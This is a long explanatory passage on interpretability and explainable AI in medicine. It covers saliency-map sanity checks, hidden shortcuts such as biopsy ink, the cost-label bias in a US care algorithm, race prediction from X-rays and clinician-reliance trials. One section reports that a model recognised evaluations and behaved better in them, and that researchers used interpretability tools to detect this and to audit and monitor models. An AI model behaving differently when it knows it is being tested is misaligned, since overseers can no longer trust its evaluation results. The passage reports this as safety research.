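The students could rely on LIME's patches because hiding a patch really did change the prediction. Many saliency maps come from a different calculation. The simplest takes the model's score S and works out, for each pixel xᵢ, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

∂S/∂xᵢ

These raw maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants that give cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network's layers.

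Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these pictures depend on what the network has learned. They made maps for a set of photographs using a trained image classifier, then replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made the maps again. They repeated this for each earlier layer in turn until all the weights were random. A map that explains the network's predictions should change a great deal, because a network with random weights only guesses.

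The simple maps changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's later layers. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers were random. They still showed a crisp outline of the bird or dog, much like the output of an edge detector, a basic image filter that involves no training.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising. Some methods gave similar-looking maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels.

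An outline of the lungs on an X-ray might therefore reassure a doctor even if the network had learned nothing about lungs. Passing these tests doesn't make a method faithful, since a map could change completely and still mark the wrong pixels. But a method that fails them shouldn't be used for debugging, and people can't spot these methods by eye because they produce some of the most attractive maps.

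### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In practice, the person debugging a model doesn't know which shortcut it has learned, or whether it has learned one. To study this, the researchers needed models whose faults they knew but could hide from the user.

The researchers started with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added an artefact (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur) to every training image in one class, then trained a model. To check that the model relied on the artefact, they added it to images from other classes and looked at whether the prediction switched. For comparison, they trained a clean model on the unaltered images.

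The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for how much a named concept matters, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The easiest task was to explain the faulty model's predictions on images that contained the artefact. If the artefact was a visible tag, a map could highlight it, and a user who already suspected the tag could use the map to confirm the suspicion.

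A user who suspects nothing has no reason to pick those images and will probably look at ordinary ones. So the researchers also compared the faulty and clean models on ordinary images, where their explanations were often too similar to alert the user. Blur was especially hard to detect because it affects the whole picture, so there is no particular area for a map to highlight.

The last comparison was a check for false alarms. On images with the artefact, the clean model's maps sometimes highlighted it too, although the model didn't rely on it. A developer who trusted such a map might discard a sound model.

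These results weaken the case for using explanations to debug models more than the husky experiment strengthens it. An explanation can help confirm a suspected shortcut, but these methods tend to miss errors nobody has thought of. The Pittsburgh team rejected their neural network because it might have errors of that kind. None of the methods would reveal a badly chosen label either, since a model can use sensible inputs to predict the wrong thing.

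### Ink marks on skin

A newer method is designed to find shortcuts without a list of possible ones drawn up beforehand. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images in ordinary language. They wanted to know why one such model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, got better at classifying skin lesions on dark skin and worse on light skin when its instructions included example cases.

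The method starts with a vocabulary of up to 20,000 common English words plus medical terms. A separate model scores how well each word fits each image. For every word, the method then finds a direction v in the internal numbers of the model under study that tracks those scores. Finally, it calculates how much the log probability of the answer "malignant", S, would change if the internal numbers a moved slightly in that direction, and averages the result over N images:

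importance = (1/N) Σ ∇S(aᵢ) · v

Testing thousands of words will turn up some apparent effects by chance, so the method repeats the calculation on resampled images and keeps only words that pass a much stricter threshold than usual.

Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images of simple shapes, where they could measure what each model relied on. The scores tracked the true effects for six of eight pairs of features. They failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom), which saliency maps handle well. In another test, a feature counted against the "positive" answer during training but was correlated with it in the images used for the explanation. The method got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a simpler method that used only correlations between words and answers.

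For the skin model, the words that raised the predicted probability of cancer included "tattoo" and "purpura", a purple discoloration caused by bleeding under the skin. The images that best matched these words showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, rather than tattoos or purpura. The model had apparently learned to associate the ink with lesions that had worried a doctor.

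This led to the prediction that ink would raise the model's estimated probability of cancer on dark skin whether or not the instructions included example cases, but on light skin only when they didn't. Janizek and colleagues tested this by using an image generator to make pictures of healthy skin with no lesion, then adding four purple dots at random places. The model's answers changed as predicted.

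The dots show that ink affects the answer, much as the swapped markers did for COVID-19. They don't show how many real patients the model would misdiagnose, or how much of the gap between skin types ink explains. A person also had to look at the images and realise that "purpura" meant ink, which was easier because researchers already knew that ink misleads skin models. Someone seeing an unfamiliar shortcut might have taken the word literally, since purpura sounds relevant to a skin diagnosis. Janizek and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to generate hypotheses. It also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which most companies don't give to outsiders.

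### Inspecting the largest models

Companies have begun to look inside their own models when a test result may be misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Anthropic. In the company's tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended. But the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers found a direction in its internal numbers that represented being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. As with the pneumonia networks, part of the good score had come from recognising where the data came from. The correction was only partial, so 8% isn't a reliable estimate of how the model behaves outside tests.

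Another approach translates the internal numbers into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a set of internal numbers into a description, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The training rewards closer matches, which favours informative descriptions. It doesn't explicitly reward faithful ones, so when the researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they checked its findings with independent methods.

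*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a simpler method, examining individual neurons (the small units that make up a network), helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in altered models. But neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text. So if developers already know what they are looking for, training a detector may work better than examining the model.

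Researchers disagree about how much inspecting a model can eventually reveal. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models, and that earlier pessimism came from misreading the evidence. He calls this a working hypothesis, and his employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in it. Nanda and colleagues, meanwhile, report that Google DeepMind's team has shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific problems.

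Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. The team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks completely, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translation tools to help monitor models in public use, but Lindsey writes that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

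## The care programme that ranked patients by cost instead of need

A model can avoid shortcuts and still do harm if its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. The best-documented medical case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. This case is a good test of whether explanations reveal a model's biases, because researchers know exactly where this bias came from.

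### How the programme chose its patients

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Which patients would benefit most from the programme is a causal question, like which pneumonia patients can safely go home. The developers replaced it with an easier question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. They then trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. It was a reasonable choice, since sicker people usually cost more,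 insurers keep exact records of costs, and no single number measures health. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but the developers left out race.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers linked the scores to medical records and checked whether equal scores meant equal health:

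E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

R is the risk score, H is a measure of health, and E is the average. The two sides were not equal. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places Black patients had lost as a result. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a working algorithm would have to predict, so 46.5% reflects an ideal case more than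 the result to expect in practice.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two patients each have the same four chronic illnesses. Patient A lives near a hospital and sees specialists regularly, which cost $12,000 last year. Patient B can't easily get time off work, skips appointments, and cost $8,000. The model is simple enough to read:

predicted cost = $2,000 + $1,000 × number of illnesses + 0.5 × last year's cost

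The formula predicts costs of $12,000 for A and $10,000 for B. If the programme takes everyone above $11,000, A gets a nurse and B doesn't. With the same past spending, B would need a fifth illness to reach the cut-off. Both predictions may still turn out to be exactly right, because B will probably keep missing appointments and so cost less. In that case, there would be no prediction error for training to correct.

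The same thing happened on a large scale in the real data, where Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distance from care, doctors' prejudice, and distrust that some studies trace to past abuses such as the Tuskegee study. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference.

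A faithful explanation of B's score would list a $2,000 baseline, $4,000 for four illnesses and $4,000 for last year's spending. These are all reasonable to include in a forecast of spending, and race isn't among them. A global explanation would be the formula, which shows no obvious problem either. Someone who knew that the programme was meant to serve the sickest might ask why B's lower spending should count as lower need. That is the right question, but asking it requires knowing the score's purpose, which is not in the formula.

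The label was also known. The industry usually used cost, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted it. People could have objected to the label without an explanation of the model, but they lacked evidence of how much harm the label did.

### Why the choice of comparison mattered

The researchers found the bias only when they compared how ill Black and white patients were, which the algorithm had never been trained to predict. Other comparisons would have missed it. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so a check of selection rates would have suggested that the algorithm favoured them. A check of its cost predictions would have shown little difference between the groups, because at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

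In the invented loan example, a table of mistakes by group was enough because it counted mistakes about repayment, the outcome the bank cared about. A similar table for the care algorithm would have counted mistakes about cost and shown few problems. Even the number of recorded illnesses is a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The true gap in health could therefore be larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 illnesses against 3.8.

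Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%. The doctors had information from each patient's records, but they saw patients one at a time, and a gap between averages is hard to notice that way. (Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors were not solely responsible.)

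### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up. None used race. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
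|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the algorithm's ability to find expensive patients fell by about a quarter. Because the inputs stayed the same, the experiment also shows that the label was the main source of the bias. Changing the label probably helped more than deleting last year's spending would have, a repair an engineer might have tried after reading the original model, much as Caruana deleted the asthma term. Procedures and medications also reflect how much care a patient gets, so a model trained on cost would still use them to predict cost.

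The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### What reading the model could still add

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to the label only because they had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs and scores and knew what it was trained to predict. They point out that outsiders can often document a disparity in a proprietary algorithm but have to guess at its cause. The most useful fact was the label, which a developer can state in one sentence of documentation. An explanation that displayed "predicted cost next year" instead of "risk" might have done more good than a list of the most important inputs.

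An auditor who reads the model could also see which inputs stand in for race. Black patients in the study had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A curve for each kind of cost would show the auditor how the model treats these differences. The auditor would need to know each patient's race to connect the curves to race, which is a good reason to record it even when the model doesn't use it.

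This kind of check is easiest with a table of named inputs, but even then the list of stand-ins can be long. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. With images, researchers may be unable to name the stand-ins.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC for identifying Black patients was at least 0.95 on chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images. The networks also did well on chest CT scans and on X-rays of hands and necks, and somewhat less well on mammograms.

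The researchers tried to find out how the networks predicted race from the images. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images reached 0.61 at best. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, made little difference. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. Some still succeeded after a filter had removed so much detail that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the image was an X-ray.

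Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the features responsible for the predictions, and saliency maps didn't help. No region consistently accounted for the predictions, and when the researchers covered the regions that the maps marked, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Researchers had a similar problem with the networks that recognised the hospital, but they could identify some of the causes there, such as the metal markers.

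The study shows that a network can learn to predict race from an image when trained to, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease uses race. The researchers go beyond their evidence when they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, because they tested no diagnoses. Other studies had found that diagnostic models perform worse for some groups, but that could have other causes. The result also may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos were much less accurate and seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients.

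Still, the finding weakens any plan to make a model fair by hiding race from it, because nobody knows what information would have to be removed. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers compare a model's performance by race, sex and age, and that image collections include patients' race so that developers can do this.

### Whether explanations can show that a model is fair

Many researchers expect more from explanations than these cases support. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types. Some articles claim that explanations help people detect unfairness, find its source or reduce it. Others claim that they help people judge fairness for themselves, or make them feel more fairly treated. The survey found that many of the claims were vague, gave no moral reason for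 the kind of fairness involved, or relied on abilities that the methods don't have.

The most common method measures how much a model relies on race or sex and treats low reliance as a sign of fairness. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022) compares this to "fairness through unawareness", the much-criticised idea that a model is fair if it never receives the sensitive attribute. The care algorithm was unfair, yet it would have got a perfect result on this test because it did not use race directly.

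Using race can also make a model fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests, where wealthier students can pay for training and retake the exam. The same score may then mean different things in different groups, and a model that is given each student's group can adjust for that. Similarly, $8,000 of past spending suggests more illness in a Black patient than in a white one, and a model trained to predict illness might use race to correct for this. A reader who saw from an explanation that the model relies on race might wrongly conclude that it discriminates.

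Definitions of fairness can also conflict. Journalists at ProPublica accused COMPAS, the court tool mentioned earlier, of discrimination because its error rates differed by race. Its maker replied that a given score meant the same risk for everyone. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a tool can satisfy both standards only in special cases, such as when it makes no mistakes. Suppose that in every group, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. If half of one group's 100 members get high scores, the tool flags 30 of that group's 40 reoffenders, or 75%. If a quarter of another group's 100 members get high scores, it flags 15 of 30, or 50%. Even a complete explanation of the tool wouldn't show which standard a court should use.

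According to studies in the survey, whether people consider a decision fair depends mostly on whether it went their way, and explanations can raise fairness ratings even for a system that the researchers had presented as unfair. Deck and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should lead people to view a system favourably only when it deserves it. People can also design explanations to hide discrimination.

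Explanations therefore have a smaller role. Once a comparison of outcomes reveals a gap, an explanation may suggest where to look for the cause. It can also help people debate whether a model should use a particular input. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that post hoc methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

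### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation may itself be less faithful for some people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four methods that explain a complicated model through a simpler imitation. They measured fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree, and compared the average with the worst-served group:

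gap = average fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

One test used LIME to explain a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. The explanations' fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. For a network that predicted deaths in intensive care, fidelity for the worse-served sex was less than one point below the average. So the problem can be serious, but it isn't universal. The intensive care test compared only men and women, so it can't show whether explanations in medicine are equally faithful for every race.

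Such gaps can make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a model rates 30% of women and 10% of men as high risk, while its imitation rates 24% of women and 16% of men that way. An auditor who examines only the imitation sees a difference of 8 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the imitation misstates the difference by exactly the gap between its average errors for the two groups, which here is 12 points (−6 for women and +6 for men). High average fidelity doesn't rule this out, because a small group has little effect on the average.

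Giving more weight to the cases that the imitation got wrong narrowed the gap on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network, but didn't eliminate it. Balancing the groups in the training data often made little difference. The group with the lowest fidelity wasn't always the smallest, so an auditor has to measure fidelity for every group.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* that adding personal information to a model can make its explanations better for one group and worse for another, while leaving its accuracy unchanged for everyone. They also describe an earlier illustration of the danger, in which explanations for men show that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, while explanations for women highlight sensible medical signs. Doctors would then overrule the model's mistakes about men but accept its mistakes about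 women.

### Race inside clinical language models

Researchers have recently looked for racial bias in the internal numbers of language models instead of fitting an imitation of them. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied two small Google Gemma 2 models. They gave the models hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Goodfire used on Pleiades, to look for features linked to race. One feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

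To see whether this feature affected the models' answers, the researchers artificially strengthened it and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models also had to give reasons, none of which mentioned race. This is good evidence that a model's stated reasons can leave out a decisive factor, but it doesn't show how strongly the feature affects answers when it isn't artificially strengthened.

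Removing the bias was harder. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients who abuse cocaine, 88% of the patients were Black. Switching off the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. But on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a disease from their notes, switching off every feature they had linked to race barely changed the answers. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tests, though in the fifth it seemed to overcorrect.

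The researchers had found those gaps by writing "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and comparing the models' answers. This test is quick and needs no access to the models' internals, but it measures only the effect of stating race. It would miss a bias that enters through other details in the notes, as the care algorithm's bias entered through spending.

Looking inside a model might eventually reveal that kind of bias, but race seems hard to separate from the model's other representations. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* that information about gender was concentrated in a few layers, where they could reliably change it, while information about race was more spread out and only partly editable. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is mixed with medical concepts in realistic notes.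 If so, an auditor who saw a feature for high blood pressure affect a prediction would have to work out whether the model was using the illness itself or using it as a sign of race. Switching the feature off could remove information that the patient's doctor needs.

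## Clinicians advised by a biased diagnostic model

The main safety argument for giving clinicians explanations is that they can ignore a model's answer if the explanation shows that it depends on something irrelevant. This assumes that they will notice the problem and act on it. The aim is appropriate reliance, following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

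An explanation can improve doctors' results without helping them judge when to rely on the model. If a model is right nine times in ten, anything that makes doctors follow it more often will probably raise their average accuracy, even an attractive picture with no useful information. A fair test of an explanation therefore has to include cases in which the model is wrong.

### A pneumonia score based on age

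Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues published a large test of this kind in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states were shown nine vignettes describing patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause, and their accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

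The first two vignettes included no AI advice, to establish a baseline. The next six included a model's rating of how likely each disease was. Three of these used a standard model, and three used models the researchers had deliberately biased. The last vignette included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each rating, while the other 231 saw only the rating.

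University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that the team trained to predict age but presented to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. It therefore gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density is a clue to age, instead of the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reported that another biased model rated overweight people as having heart failure, and that its maps highlighted body fat.

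Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Advice | Change from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each judgement was in effect a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The biased models removed about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that most of this loss was in specificity, meaning that the added errors were mostly diagnoses of diseases that the patients didn't have.

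With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have slightly reduced clinicians' accuracy, or they may have recovered as many as 7.2 of the 11.3 points lost, but they probably didn't recover the whole loss. Even with the maps, clinicians probably did at least 4.9 points worse than with no AI.

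With the standard model, clinicians who saw the maps gained 1.5 points more than those who didn't. The difference was about the same with the biased models. If the maps had helped clinicians recognise bad advice, they should have helped much more with the biased models, which gave more of it. However, neither difference is measured precisely enough to establish whether they did.

The researchers made the explanations as obvious as they could. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, and were surprised when the explanations didn't help. One possible reason is that a doctor has to know that the bright area of a heat map determined the rating, and then conclude that the rating is worthless. She might instead suppose that the model has detected something subtle in the bones. The students in the husky experiment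 had an easier task, because they were asked directly how the classifier worked.

The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Radiologists might have understood the maps better. A clinician who used the same model every day might also notice, with or without a map, that it kept diagnosing pneumonia in elderly patients.

### Marked regions and comparison images

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024, a team at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland tested 220 participants, who were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious assistant called ChestAId, which the researchers described to them as about as accurate as an expert. Radiologists had prepared the advice in advance, and each participant received correct advice on six cases and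 wrong advice on two.

Some participants saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the X-ray next to a typical image of the proposed disease. Everyone looked at the X-ray before the advice appeared, then accepted, changed or rejected the advice. Their accuracy was:

| Advice | With a marked region | With a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
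| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was statistically significant when the advice was correct but not when it was wrong, though the experiment included too few wrong answers to rule out a real difference there. No group received advice without an explanation, so the results can't establish whether either kind of explanation is better than none. The participants also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so it is unclear how many the wrong advice misled and how many would have made a mistake anyway.

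Experience seems to partly protect clinicians from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

To explain why the marked regions helped, the Johns Hopkins team used a measure they call simple trust. They divided how closely a doctor's diagnosis agreed with the advice by the seconds the doctor spent considering it, so quick agreement gives a high score and quick disagreement a negative one. The researchers interpret a high score as "reliance without verification". Marked regions raised the score whether the advice was right or wrong.

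A doctor who decides quickly may still have checked the advice, because a box speeds up checking by showing her where to look. For example, one of the X-rays showed a broken rib, which is easy to overlook. With correct advice, participants got this case right 64% of the time with a box and 46% with a comparison image. But faster checking can't be the whole explanation, because participants who properly checked wrong advice should have rejected it.

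Even so, a hospital might reasonably prefer the boxes. In the experiment, three quarters of the advice was correct, which gives an overall accuracy of

0.75 × 92.8% + 0.25 × 23.6% ≈ 75.5%

with boxes, against 70.5% with comparison images. If these estimates are right, boxes give better results whenever more than a quarter of the advice is correct. They do this by making doctors follow the advice more readily, and nothing in the results suggests that they help doctors recognise when it is wrong. The participants themselves seemed unaware of the effect, as they rated the advice about equally useful with either kind of explanation.

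### Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4

A box only shows where a model found something, whereas a language model can write out the argument for a diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for these written explanations.

In one study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis. One group had no help, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model that is far behind current ones. Depending on the group, the advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

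The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The 12.2 points include the benefit of having a diagnosis from GPT-4 at all, so a comparison with the plain diagnosis better measures the benefit of the reasoning. That difference was 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

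Better diagnoses probably explain part of the 7.2-point gain over the plain format, but not all of it. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more correct case out of 20. If 50% of radiologists would get that case right with wrong advice and 90% with correct advice, the extra correct diagnosis would raise their average accuracy over the 20 cases by 2 points. Even if it took them from 0% to 100% on that case, it would add only 5 points. This estimate assumes that the two formats gave equally good answers on the other 19 cases.

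Spitzer and colleagues ran two checks, which gave different results. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a radiologist being right were still about two thirds higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis. But when they kept only the cases on which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. In those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list. They object that the second check leaves out the cases where GPT-4's support mattered most. It does, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to separate the effect of a better explanation from that of a better answer.

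Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures give little support to this. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. When GPT-4 gave a list, the table uses the diagnosis it ranked first.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Plain diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
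|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | No cases | 63.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning looks protective only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors feel such a list covers every possibility, so they stop thinking of others.

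The radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors than when it didn't, which is unexpected if they were checking it. They may have recognised that the diagnosis was right. Each percentage comes from only a few of the 20 cases, so the small differences mean little, but the table suggests that the reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept good advice.

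The reasoning may not have been faithful either, because in the example Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4 gives its diagnosis before listing the findings that support it.

### Ten clinicians with ten different reactions

These experiments compare group averages, which can hide large differences between individuals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one obstetric doctor to estimate how many weeks old a fetus was from an ultrasound image of its head. Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw a model's estimate in the second, and in the third also saw an explanation, which showed parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the new one.

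The researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They measured trust with a questionnaire. One of their measures of reliance was an established one called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 26, and she changes her answer to 27. She has moved three of the four weeks towards the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had switched to the model's.

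This shows how much she relied on the model but not whether she should have, so Nicolson and colleagues also compare the model's error with that of her first estimate. If the fetus is 25 weeks old, the model was closer, so moving towards it was appropriate and staying at 30 would have been under-reliance. If the fetus is 29 weeks old, she was closer, and moving towards the model was over-reliance.

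This definition avoids the need to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct, but it can give strange results for small changes. If the true age is 29 weeks and the sonographer changes her estimate from 30 to 29.5, this counts as over-reliance even though her estimate improves. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to judge whether the clinician had good reason to change the estimate, regardless of whether the change improved it.

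The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. When they also saw the explanations, their error fell to 14.3 days and appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% of the images to 69.2%, but neither of these changes was significant. Their trust in the model did not change significantly either. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates.

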